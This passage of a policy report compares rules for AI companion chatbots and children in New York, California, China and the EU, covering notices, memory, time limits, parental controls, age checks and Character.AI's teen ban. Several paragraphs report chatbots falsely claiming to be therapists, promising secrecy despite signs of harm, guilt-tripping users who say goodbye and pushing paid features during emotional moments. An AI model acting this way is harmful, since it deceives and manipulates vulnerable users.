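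The attorney general can issue regulations that clarify the terms. Her office helped to develop the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, so it should know what the sponsor intended. The law authorises the office to complete any necessary rules before 1 January. If it doesn't, companies will at first have to guess what the terms mean.

Some vagueness is unavoidable, because a list of forbidden phrases would be easy to evade. California's "excessive" and "reasonable" are vague too. But a company can at least check whether a compliment is "disproportionate to the context", while under "flattery or sycophancy" it has to decide whether any compliment is safe. New York could fix much of this problem by defining flattery and limiting the clause on opinions to those that discourage children from seeking help or urge them to come back.

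### What schools and pupils might lose

The Business Council of New York State warned in May 2026 that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential online tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) also asked legislators to set the bill aside. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says the signed law could force companies to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants, as Brinsa reports.

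As written, the law bans chatbot features, not access to chatbots. A company may give a 14-year-old a chatbot that explains photosynthesis or finds the error in her code, as long as it doesn't claim to be her friend. Neither task requires the chatbot to claim emotions. The industry groups also have a financial interest in avoiding the rules, and the Business Council was writing about an earlier version.

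Still, a company has to make that plain chatbot reliable. If it can't be sure that its model will never say "I'm so proud of you", excluding minors may cost less than risking repeated penalties. California creates a similar incentive. Eichen and Leong explain that a company that identifies and excludes children there escapes nearly all of its duties, though it must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so. Pupils in either state could therefore lose a useful tutor, even though no legislator voted to take it away.

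The risk is smaller in California because companies there only have to take reasonable measures. New York could adopt that standard for praise and opinions while keeping its stricter rule on encouraging self-harm. It could also exempt clearly labelled educational characters.

### Free speech

Tech:NYC also says that New York's vague wording raises First Amendment concerns. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. The judge in Garcia v. Character Technologies declined to treat it as protected speech at that stage because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model were speech. She did let Character.AI rely on its users' right to receive speech. The suit settled before an appeals court could consider either point, so the ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view.

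If the output counts as speech, New York will have to deal with Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association, the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to minors. The court rejected California's argument that games were different from books because they were interactive. It also rejected the state's research, which showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression. Under that standard, New York would have trouble justifying a ban on claimed emotions, because no study has yet shown that these claims harm children more than adults, or that they cause children lasting harm.

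Some of the clauses have a good defense. A chatbot that says "I care" to a distressed child is making a false statement about itself, unlike a monster in a game, which the player knows is fictional. States have more freedom to stop companies from misleading customers than to restrict stories. Since 1968, the Supreme Court has also allowed states to keep minors from getting some sexual material that adults may buy.

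These arguments give much weaker support to the clause on opinions and the one that seems to stop a chatbot from playing Marie Curie. A labelled historical character deceives few teenagers, and an opinion about a film deceives nobody about anything important. Those clauses are the most likely to fail in court. Both laws are severable, so a judge could strike down those clauses and leave the limits on sexual content and encouragement to self-harm in force.

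## Reminders, memory, time limits and parental controls

Limits on what a chatbot may say don't stop a child from talking to it alone until two in the morning. Other safeguards change the circumstances of the conversation, and each is meant to interrupt a different step between a friendly persona and harm. Notices are meant to correct a child's belief that they are talking to a person, memory limits to slow how quickly the child grows close to the chatbot, and time limits to protect sleep and friendships. Parental controls and crisis rules are meant to bring in another person before the child gets hurt.

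The table compares the two American states with China, whose rules for human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Chinese column is based on the complete Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). New York's 2025 AI companion law requires the notices and crisis referrals shown for that state, and Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* summarises the law.

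| Safeguard | California (children, from 1 July 2027) | New York | China (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | Repeated in long conversations, in a child's language | Regular notices for all ages | Notice for all ages, plus a pop-up at signs of dependence |
| Memory | Off by default, with looser terms from 16 | From 1 January 2027, no use of a minor's personal matters from earlier sessions or after 12 hours | Users may delete their chats |
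| Time | One hour per session and two per day by default | No limit | Reminder every two hours for all ages; optional limits for minors |
| Parents | May change the defaults, and may block access under 16 | No controls | Must consent for under-14s; may get alerts and block characters |
| Crisis | Referral, then a parent or a direct helpline link if danger is imminent | Referral for all ages | Intervention, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact |
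| Checks | Company's own risk assessment; audits of large companies | Lawsuits by the attorney general | Assessment filed with a provincial regulator |

*A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes California's Adam's Law as building on SB 243, the state's 2025 companion chatbot law. But the text in GovBuddy also repeals SB 243's special duties towards users a company knows are minors. Those duties include a break reminder every three hours, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). The repeal has no delayed date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, while most of the replacements begin on 1 July. For those six months, California would require less for children than it does now. The legislature may not have intended this, and companies are free to keep their reminders.

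### Notices that the chatbot is a machine

A notice helps most when the user has a false belief to correct. A 4-year-old may well have one but can't read a label, so California's requirement that the format suit a child presumably means a toy would have to speak its notice aloud.

The persona can also contradict the notice. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at a Paris university, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, tested three chatbots with invented users in December 2025 and January 2026. Character.AI kept a small line under the text box stating that the character was AI, but the character claimed to be a therapist, referred to its professional obligations and avoided stating clearly that it was an artificial system. A troubled user reads the character's replies far more closely than the small print, so a notice can't replace a rule that the persona must not claim to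 be human or qualified.

Many users who are attached to a chatbot already know it isn't human. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), most of the Replika users described bonds as strong as those they had with people, or stronger, while remaining aware that Replika was artificial. Guingrich and Graziano found that adults who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human-like. A reminder that the chatbot is artificial might weaken that impression, but it wouldn't remove the wish for company that encouraged it.

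In an opinion paper published in February 2026, health and media researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that compulsory reminders could do damage and are unlikely to reduce risk much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot to talk to (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They worry most about lonely users, who may feel worse when a pop-up reminds them that their only confidant isn't a person. They add that reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*).

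If they are right, China requires its most prominent notice at the worst moment, because the pop-up must appear when a user shows signs of excessive dependence. California's law gives companies more choice about when to show the notice. A company could show it at the start of a session and repeat it during small talk, rather than interrupt a girl who is describing her parents' divorce.

However, the paper is an argument, not an experiment, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want others to study how reminders affect emotional dependence. The nearest thing to a test with children is Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which children felt less close to the transparent chatbot, but its disclaimer was only one of several differences in style. Notices are very easy to add and protect the few users who are really deceived, but they are a poor reason to relax any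 other safeguard.

### What the chatbot remembers

Persistent memory lets Robin, the invented best friend, ask on Tuesday how Monday's maths test went. Namvarpour and colleagues, who studied teenagers' overreliance, advise designers to recognise that remembered details and a shared history can deepen a bond. They also want users to have clear ways to delete memories and start again.

California will require companies to keep this memory off for children unless a parent turns it on. The rules are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. A company may store their old conversations so that they can continue them, as long as it doesn't use the conversations to build a lasting profile. The law also seems to let a company leave memory on by default at these ages if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening the other safeguards. One such control would stop the chatbot from returning to subjects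 the company has identified as risky.

Clause (f) of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that it acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. Parents cannot lift this prohibition.

A chatbot that forgets earlier conversations can lose information that would help it protect a child. For example, a boy might tell a chatbot on Sunday night that he has been thinking about suicide, then open a new session on Monday and ask for help with a goodbye letter to his friends. If the chatbot had access to Sunday's conversation, it could ask whether he is safe. Otherwise, it might assume he is moving away and help him write the letter.

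California avoids this problem because its definition of persistent memory excludes information needed for a child's safety. New York's clause has no such exception, so OpenAI's temporary safety notes, which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, would appear to be unlawful for minors there. A company could argue that a separate monitoring system, rather than the companion, was using the information, but it would be much better for the legislature to add the exception.

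The New York rule also has milder drawbacks. A girl with dyslexia would have to tell her chatbot tutor about it at every session, because it is health information, or at least personal information. In California the tutor could probably remember it, since the law exempts users' preferences, including educational settings.

The benefit that should outweigh these drawbacks is plausible but hard to measure. Every chatbot in Shen and colleagues' 30-day simulation had memories of earlier days, so there was none without them for comparison. A child can also tell the chatbot again what it has forgotten, such as details about her sister. Having to do so every evening might make the friendship feel less close, or it might only annoy her, as it did some of the children who used ChaCha.

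The change could hurt a child who already has a companion. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for measuring emotional bonds with AI, includes strong negative feelings after an AI's memory is deleted among the signs of emotional dependence. A child who has confided in the same character for a year may feel that a new default has taken away a friend. Companies could reduce the shock by warning users well in advance and explaining what will change.

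A company may also keep a child's conversations after its chatbot has stopped remembering them. Snapchat pins its chatbot, My AI, to the top of a user's list of friends. According to SciencesPo's clinic and BEUC's reading of its privacy policy, the company does not collect messages between users, but it does collect what they tell My AI and may use it for advertising. A 13-year-old could easily miss that difference. California will ban companies from using personal information from children's chats to target advertisements at them. It will also require companies to keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years in certain cases, regardless of what the chatbot is allowed to remember.

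### Time limits and notifications

California's default limits are one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. The daily limit covers all the companion chatbots that one company controls, so a child could spend two hours with one company's chatbot and then two with a competitor's. The law also does not define how long a break must last before a new session begins.

Some teenagers on Reddit described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. California's default limit of two hours a day would directly restrict that kind of use, but it would do much less about attachment because it still allows up to 14 hours a week. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, adults talked to a chatbot for at most 50 minutes a week, and the friendlier versions still left them sadder when conversations ended. In one of BEUC's test sessions, which lasted about half an hour, Replika moved from friendship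 to romance, although it was still set to "friend" and the tester had not explicitly asked for the change. California's limits would not have interrupted any of these conversations.

Shorter sessions may also help because OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. This helps only if the child starts a new conversation after the break. A teenager who continues an old one, which California allows from age 16, could bring back all the earlier messages.

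A timer can also end a conversation just when a child needs help. A boy may talk about football for 55 minutes before he mentions that somebody is hurting him. The law's text contains no exception for this, though a company must still refer a suicidal child to a crisis service. A well-designed chatbot would give that help before closing. Time limits also apply to every kind of use, so a girl who has spent two hours revising chemistry with a general assistant may be locked out for the evening if the assistant counts as a companion chatbot. Her parents can change the setting if she has linked her account to theirs.

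California also requires push notifications to be off by default, so that a companion chatbot cannot use them to draw a child back. The default would not cover the reminder emails that BEUC's testers received from Character.AI after a period of inactivity, or Replika's daily rewards and extra points for longer messages. Just Security reports that laws in Oregon and Washington, which take effect on 1 January 2027, restrict reward loops for minors and messages in which a chatbot acts abandoned.

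In China, when users of any age ask to stop by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. The rule is well aimed, given De Freitas's evidence that companion apps respond to goodbyes with guilt-inducing messages. It doesn't restrict anyone who wants to keep talking, so there is no good reason to confine it to children.

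### Parents and emergencies

Parental controls work only if parents use them. California's law sensibly keeps the protective settings in place when no parent has linked an account, so a child whose parent is busy or uninterested still has memory and notifications off and the time limits on. Companies must also promote the controls to parents, and from 2028 they must test every two years whether samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features.

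A parent who links an account can loosen every default. This is reasonable when a 17-year-old wants help with a long project, but less reassuring when the parent agrees just to end an argument.

When a company judges a threat of suicide or self-harm to be both credible and imminent, it has two options: notify the linked parent, or give the child a quick way to reach the American crisis line 988 or a similar service. It may not notify the parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child. If it does notify the parent, it must tell the child that it is doing so.

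The exception is important for a boy who wants to die because his father beats him, but the company can apply it only if it knows about the beatings. He may have mentioned them three weeks ago or only hinted at them. If the company isn't sure, the helpline is safer because it does not alert the father.

Another section of the law requires a company to notify a parent "if practicable" once it knows that a child has seriously harmed himself because of his conversations with the chatbot, but that section doesn't repeat the exception for dangerous homes. The legislature should copy the exception into it, because a company would have to stretch the word "practicable" to avoid notifying an abusive parent. Parents can also still use California's general privacy law to request their child's personal information, which could include what he wrote about them.

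China requires providers to contact a user's guardian or emergency contact when the user, whatever their age, is clearly in mortal danger. This at least lets the provider reach an aunt or a teacher instead of the guardian, if the child was able to register one as the emergency contact.

Children who know that a parent may receive an alert could confide less, or move to an app without linked accounts. But it is worse for a chatbot to promise secrecy. In BEUC's tests, Character.AI's therapist persona repeatedly promised to tell nobody, even after signs of serious harm. California requires companies to tell children with linked accounts, in age-appropriate language, that a parent may be notified. Children who have read that notice can at least decide what to disclose.

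All these duties depend on the chatbot detecting the danger. BEUC's testers found that Replika changed its manner at the first sign of self-harm and sent international helplines when the user confirmed suicidal thoughts, but Liao and colleagues recorded Replika answering a suicidal user as if wishing her good night. The two tests used different users and wording, and a company could pass one and fail the other. Teenagers often hint at suicidal thoughts, so a protocol that responds only to plain statements will miss many of them.

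### How a regulator would know

A parent can see whether a timer works, but not whether the company tested its crisis protocol properly. California will require companies to assess risks before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The company must summarise its findings, describe its methods and name the public tests and research it consulted. If it used only public tests, it must justify that. It must then take and document reasonable measures against the risks it identified.

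The company assesses itself, and the definition of harm is fairly narrow. Psychological harm counts only if it is severe and a company could reasonably foresee it in "a reasonable child". Slowly losing interest in one's friends may not be severe enough. The "reasonable child" standard may also exclude unusually anxious children, who may need the protection most.

After its first independent audit, a company must have another every two years, and also before any major modification that its own assessment shows to be riskier for children. The auditor describes the safeguards and how the company tested them. The company sends the attorney general a summary and publishes a shorter one. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause but must keep it confidential, so parents and researchers will see only the shorter summary.

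The exemption for companies with revenue under $500 million lasts until 2032. It spares small firms a large cost, but it probably covers many of the companion apps that did worst in safety tests, because companion apps typically have far less traffic than general assistants. California would therefore audit OpenAI but let most makers of romantic characters check their own products.

Companies must let outsiders report risks to them, and the attorney general must set up a public complaints system by 2028. The law does not require companies to report serious incidents to the state on their own initiative. New York's new law also provides a complaints website but does not require risk assessments or audits.

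California's checks will show whether the safeguards exist and whether people can find them, but they don't require anyone to track whether real children sleep more, see more of their friends or get help sooner. The defaults start only in July 2027, so nobody can have measured their effect yet. Before then, a company could learn a good deal by introducing the settings to randomly chosen groups of children at slightly different times and comparing the groups.

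### China

China's measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exempt services such as customer support, study aids and work assistants that don't involve such interaction. Providers may not flatter or indulge users of any age to the point of causing emotional dependence, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service.

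Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives, partners or other intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other human-like service. Providers must also build a "minor mode" with reality reminders and time limits. Guardians can use this mode to receive risk alerts, see an overview of use and restrict spending.

The government also checks earlier than the American states do. A provider must assess its service and file a report when it launches, when it adds relevant features, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Provincial officials review the reports each year, and app stores must check them before listing an app. Just Security notes that the assessment has no separate category for dependence, although the rules were written to address that risk.

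The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about $30,000, for cases that endanger life and cause harm. Authorities can also suspend a service, which probably worries a large company more.

The measures' first effects went well beyond children. Doubao and Qwen, China's two biggest consumer AI apps, closed their custom personas on the day the measures took effect, ten days after announcing the closures. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so. Some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. The measures did not ban such characters for adults, but the companies apparently found it safer to remove them than to judge which ones caused dependence. New York's vague clauses could make companies similarly cautious.

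Doubao's owner directed its users to Maoxiang, a companion app from the same company. Maoxiang's minor mode sensibly keeps only four personas: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a tutor in classical Chinese and a homework helper. But according to the app's privacy policy in July, the mode was off by default, so a child could keep the other characters by leaving it off.

These reports describe what companies did, but they don't show whether Chinese children became less dependent on chatbots. That would be hard to tell because every provider faced the same deadline, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

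In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) call the measures' criterion for identifying vulnerable people too simple and propose also considering users' mental state. The measures give special protection to minors and the elderly, so a severely depressed 30-year-old gets only the general rules. The criticism is fair, but applying their proposal would require providers to ask about users' mental health or infer it from their chats, and both are more intrusive than asking for an age.

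### The European Union

The European Union has no law specifically for companion chatbots. It relies on general laws about AI, data and consumers, and several of these treat children differently from adults.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, a duty that the Act as adopted set to start in August 2026. It also prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Children can qualify because of their age, but SciencesPo's clinic and BEUC say that loneliness or grief alone does not qualify an adult, and they criticise this gap. They also consider the threshold of significant harm too high for psychological damage, and want the Act to cover dependence without proof of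 physical injury.

Consumer law is more flexible. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts normally consider whether a practice would mislead an average, reasonably well-informed consumer. If a company aims the practice at a group that is especially vulnerable because of age or credulity, they consider the average member of that group instead. Character.AI once advertised "AI that feels alive". A court might decide that most adults would take this as a boast and that many 13-year-olds would not. The slogan could then be lawful in an advertisement for adults but unlawful in one for children, and the court would not need to find that chatbots harm children more in general.

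Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that relies on consent to process the data of a child under 16 needs a parent's permission, although member states may lower that age to 13. In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million under the regulation, partly because it had no valid legal basis for processing users' data.

BEUC's tests give some idea of what European users encountered under these rules. The testers invented three users and matched each with a chatbot. Mark, who wanted a girlfriend, was matched with Replika; Maya, who asked about her mental health and a violent relationship, with a Character.AI therapist; and Anna, a minor, with My AI.

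My AI did best. It refused romantic and sexual conversations with Anna, directed her to trusted adults and offered crisis resources, even when the tester kept pushing. But it ended some conversations abruptly while she was in distress. The Character.AI therapist recognised domestic violence but did not respond more urgently when Maya mentioned a child in the home. Replika prompted Mark to pay for a subscription when conversations became emotionally or sexually intense.

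Each invented user talked to only one chatbot, so the tests can't show whether Anna got better treatment because she was a minor or because Snapchat's My AI is stricter with everyone. The testers could have told these explanations apart by also testing My AI with an invented adult who had Anna's problems.

SciencesPo's clinic and BEUC recommend dashboards and alerts for parents, protective defaults, and a ban on simulated romantic exclusivity with minors. They also want the Digital Fairness Act to prohibit addictive design and exploitative personalisation. The Act was only a plan when they wrote, so Replika's rewards and well-timed subscription offers had to be judged under a 2005 directive.

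## Age checks and the exclusion of minors

Maoxiang's minor mode protects a child only if somebody switches it on. Every rule that treats children differently has a similar weakness, because a company can't apply it without some way of telling who is a child.

The one alternative to age checks is to give every user the child's version. California's law expressly permits this, and a company in New York that withheld the 12 forbidden features from everybody would not need to check ages either. Children would also gain nothing by lying about their age. But adults would lose whatever the children's rules take away. Users of a homework assistant might hardly notice, while an app built around romantic characters would have little left to sell. Some of the protections also make no sense for adults. Taken literally, California's defaults would limit adults to two hours a day unless their parents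 changed the setting.

Companies that want to offer adults more than the child's version will therefore need age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating a user's age.

### Asking the user, the phone or the passport office

The cheapest way to check users' ages is to ask them. Most services set a minimum age of 13, and many rely mainly on the age users give when they sign up, according to Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*. A child can get past this check by entering a false birth year. The researcher Pilyoung Kim told Axios that when she tested OpenAI's parental controls with her 15-year-old son, it wasn't hard to get round them by opening a new account with an older age.

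New York's law accepts users' own statements of their age only when they say they are minors, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. This is sensible because few adults have a reason to pretend to be minors. California's proposed regulations treat self-declaration as insufficient.

A phone can also supply the user's age. Eichen and Leong explain that California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to collect a user's age at account setup and pass it to apps as one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. A company that receives this signal is treated as knowing the user's age range and can't later claim otherwise, but it learns very little else about the user. The signal may not reach a chatbot that a child opens in a web browser. And if nobody checks the age entered at setup, it is still self-declared, once for the whole phone.

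ITIF prefers an optional version, in which parents set a "child flag" on a device and apps with age-restricted content must check for it. Adults would not have to prove their age. The flag would also cover apps that parents have never heard of, and parents often don't know which apps their children use. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that parents mentioned companion platforms about half as often as teenagers did, although the two groups mentioned general assistants at similar rates. But a parent who sees no danger has little reason to set the flag.

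Identity documents are more accurate, but they reveal far more than a company needs to know, and some adults have none. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that either needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. California's proposed regulations also allow cryptographic checks, in which an organisation that already knows the user's age, such as a bank, could issue a digitally signed statement that the user is over 18. The chatbot company would verify the signature without learning the user's name.

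### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation needs only a photograph. The software learns from pictures of people whose ages are known, then estimates the age of a new face. The American standards agency NIST tests such software in its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024). In NIST slides from 2025, the average errors of five products ranged from 3.0 to 5.5 years.

An error of three years is a serious problem at a cut-off of 18. The usual solution is to set the cut-off higher, as shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. A hypothetical calculation shows the trade-off, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve, average three years in size and are as likely to be too high as too low.

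| Estimated age needed to pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 22-year-olds sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 14% |
| 21 | 14% | 40% |
| 25 | 2% | 79% |

NIST's "Challenge 25" test, which uses the highest of these cut-offs, measures how reliably software flags people close to 17 for further checks (Biometric Update, *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance*). In the first round, in May 2024, the best product wrongly passed 4.7% of them and the worst 35.3% (Biometric Update, *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS*). In a later update, the lowest rate was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point (Biometric Update, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*).

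The improvement is real, but a company that uses a cut-off of 18 can't claim the 1.7% figure. ITIF cites a 99.3% success rate with 13- to 17-year-olds for software from the company Yoti, but it doesn't give the cut-off, so the number is hard to interpret.

Separating children of different ages is harder still. In October 2024, a Yoti product had an average error of 1.88 years for 13- to 16-year-olds, the lowest in NIST's test, yet its true positive rate for that group was only 57% (Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*). Newer software may do better, but a photograph can't reliably distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. This complicates safeguards that change in stages, including California's terms on memory, which loosen at 16.

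According to NIST's slides, the average error fell to between 2.0 and 3.8 years when the software also had an earlier photo of the same person at a known age. A company would have to keep a child's photograph to use this method, but New York's law generally requires it to delete information collected for an age check immediately afterwards. NIST's test did not cover whether the camera was pointed at a live person or what happens when estimation fails, so software that scored well might still accept a boy who holds up a picture of his father.

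### Predicting age from behaviour

OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed and when the user is active, according to ITIF. Users it classifies as minors get an under-18 version with more filters, and an adult placed in that version by mistake can leave it by taking a selfie.

A system that estimates age from a user's activity can catch a child who lied at sign-up, and honest users don't have to do anything unless it gets their age wrong. But it may mistake a teacher who asks about algebra homework every evening for a pupil. A new account, like the one Kim and her son used, is probably the hardest case because it has no history.

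A system that identifies children by their behavior requires a company to study how all its users behave. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how well such a system works.

### A worked example

Even a low error rate can misclassify many adults as children, because most chatbot users are adults. Suppose a hypothetical service has one million users, 10% of them children, and its system correctly flags 90% of the children but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 90,000 children and 45,000 adults.

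| | Children | Adults | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as children | 90,000 | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Treated as adults | 10,000 | 855,000 | 865,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system misses 10,000 children and flags 45,000 adults, so a third of the people it flags are adults. If only 2% of the users were children, it would flag 18,000 children and 49,000 adults, so nearly three quarters of the people flagged would be adults. A company with few young users therefore inconveniences many more adults for each child it finds.

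A company can miss fewer children by flagging anyone whose age it is unsure about, but it will then flag more adults too. How much that matters depends on what flagged users lose and how they can get it back. Losing a flirtatious character until they take a selfie is a minor problem for adults, but losing all access is much more serious if they have no document to prove their age.

### The cost in privacy and access

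An age check can link a person's name to what may be their most private conversations. ITIF argues that some adults will stop using a service rather than give up their anonymity. Face scans would not require a name, but their accuracy varies with image quality, age, gender and region of birth, so they will wrongly block some groups more often than others.

These drawbacks depend heavily on how the age checks are designed. *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the British data regulator reviewed 14 age-assurance providers and said companies can verify ages without threatening people's privacy. New York forbids companies to use the information they collect for age checks for any other purpose. That is a good rule, but users can't see whether a company has obeyed it.

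Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a company's promises may have to hold after it is sold. The deal covers 21 million accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says chat histories will move to the buyer with the platform, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. Excluding minors is welcome, though it presumably depends on the age the company has on record. If a 14-year-old had passed as 20, her conversations would be transferred with the adults'.

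### What a chatbot can do with a child's age

Knowing a user's age has a clear benefit, at least for younger children. Arif and colleagues measured this benefit with KIDBench, a test based on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. They wrote 500 questions in ten categories, including bullying, self-harm and online privacy, and put them to 13 models in three ways.

In the first condition, nothing showed that the user was a child, as in a question about whether it is okay to lie if it makes someone happy. In the second, the wording included a hint, such as a mention of a school friend's funny-looking drawing. In the third, the question had no hint, but the model was told in its instructions that it was responding to a child aged 7 to 11. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safe content, suitable language, emotional support and sensible limits.

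Without any sign that the user was a child, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Hints that the user was a child raised the scores by 8.6% to 46.8%. Stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%, bringing every model above 3.8.

Part of this gain comes from how the test works. A model given no hint that the user is a child will naturally use adult vocabulary, which lowers its KIDBench score. But the researchers found gains across a broad range of qualities. Without a hint, 79.6% of the answers also lacked adequate safeguards, such as directing the child to a suitable adult.

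Hints that the user was a child reduced answers that enabled something harmful or escalated the situation inappropriately only from 13.5% to 10.2%, and factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6%. The test covered ordinary models without a companion role and did not include teenagers. Mock and colleagues found similar results with simulated adolescents, but they gave the models the user's age and also told them to focus on safety.

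Hints that a user is a child are useful because they don't depend on an age check. A girl who has signed up as a 25-year-old may still mention her form teacher. A chatbot that became more careful in response would protect some of the 10,000 children missed in the worked example, and an adult it misjudged would lose very little.

### Character.AI shuts out its young users

On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from talking to its characters (Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). It first limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit until open-ended chat ended by 25 November. The company replaced chat with tools for making videos, stories and streams with characters, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. To check ages, it combined its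 own age-prediction model with checks by an outside company, Persona.

The company had already tried content filters and parental controls. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it now said that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This comes close to a claim that no restricted persona would be safe enough. But the company also faced lawsuits and questions from regulators, which gave it other reasons to withdraw, so its decision is weak evidence that a safer version was impossible.

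Some teenagers took the loss badly. A 13-year-old spoke of losing her memories with the characters, and another user wrote of crying for days, according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. Another had used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. These reactions suggest that some users had become very attached, which supports the ban, but also that losing access quickly hurt them, which counts against how it was done.

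The ban also ended uses that had little to do with companionship. Researchers who studied young people on the platform say it stopped the more creative and playful experiments these users were making with AI (The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026)). The story tools may preserve some of this, but a teenager can no longer improvise a scene with a character that replies.

### Where the young users went

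About 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users were minors, according to SiliconANGLE, which makes roughly two million people. There is no good count of how many of them gave up companions, moved to another app, or stayed by claiming to be adults. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that before the ban, the company enforced its age limits weakly and users could easily sign up with a false age.

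The best evidence that teenagers are moving to other platforms comes from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). Its reporter found teenagers on Reddit pleading for alternatives and small developers competing to provide them. One developer, who put his core users at 16 to 25, said "you'd be stupid not to" try to profit from the people leaving Character.AI. Many of the platforms only asked users to tick a box to confirm their age. Some offered characters built around incest, coercion or self-harm, including one looking for a "perfect suicide partner".

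Privacy was also worse on Seewa AI. The app told users that what happened with their companion stayed between the two of them, but its only developer could read every conversation. He had also built a system that emailed messages such as "I miss you" to users who had stopped replying.

These interviews show that less careful apps recruited Character.AI's former users, but not how many children joined them. Seewa AI had fewer than 400 users. OpenCharacter, which drew its early users from Character.AI communities, had about 100,000 and collected no data on their ages. Even if all of OpenCharacter's users had been children shut out by the ban, they would make up only about 5% of the two million. The Bureau reviewed dozens of platforms, though, so the total could be higher. The ban probably made things worse for the children who moved to one of these platforms.

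Researchers could learn more by comparing 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds, who are much alike except that the ban applied only to the younger group. If the younger group's sleep, loneliness or use of other apps changed after November 2025 and the older group's did not, the ban would be a likely cause.

### Bills in the US Congress

Congress is considering both exclusion and milder measures. ITIF's August 2026 paper describes the main bills.

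| Bill | What it would do | Stage by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Require age verification for companions and ban minors from them | Through Senate committee |
| KIDS Act | Require online services to design their features to prevent harm to minors; require crisis referrals by chatbots | Passed the House in June |
| CHATBOT Act | Require family accounts for under-13s, with limits on time and memory | Introduced in the Senate in April |
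| CHAT Act 2.0 | Ask users their age, then require a parent's contact details and protective settings for minors | Introduced in the Senate in July |

The CHAT Act has moved away from exclusion. Its first version would have kept minors off companion chatbots unless a parent registered the account, but the second lets them in with protections. The second version relies on self-reported age, which avoids the privacy risks of verification but makes the protections very easy to evade. California also chose protections over exclusion. Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which ITIF describes as a ban on companions for under-18s, before he signed Adam's Law.

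As of 30 November 2026, no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026).

### Australia and the United Kingdom

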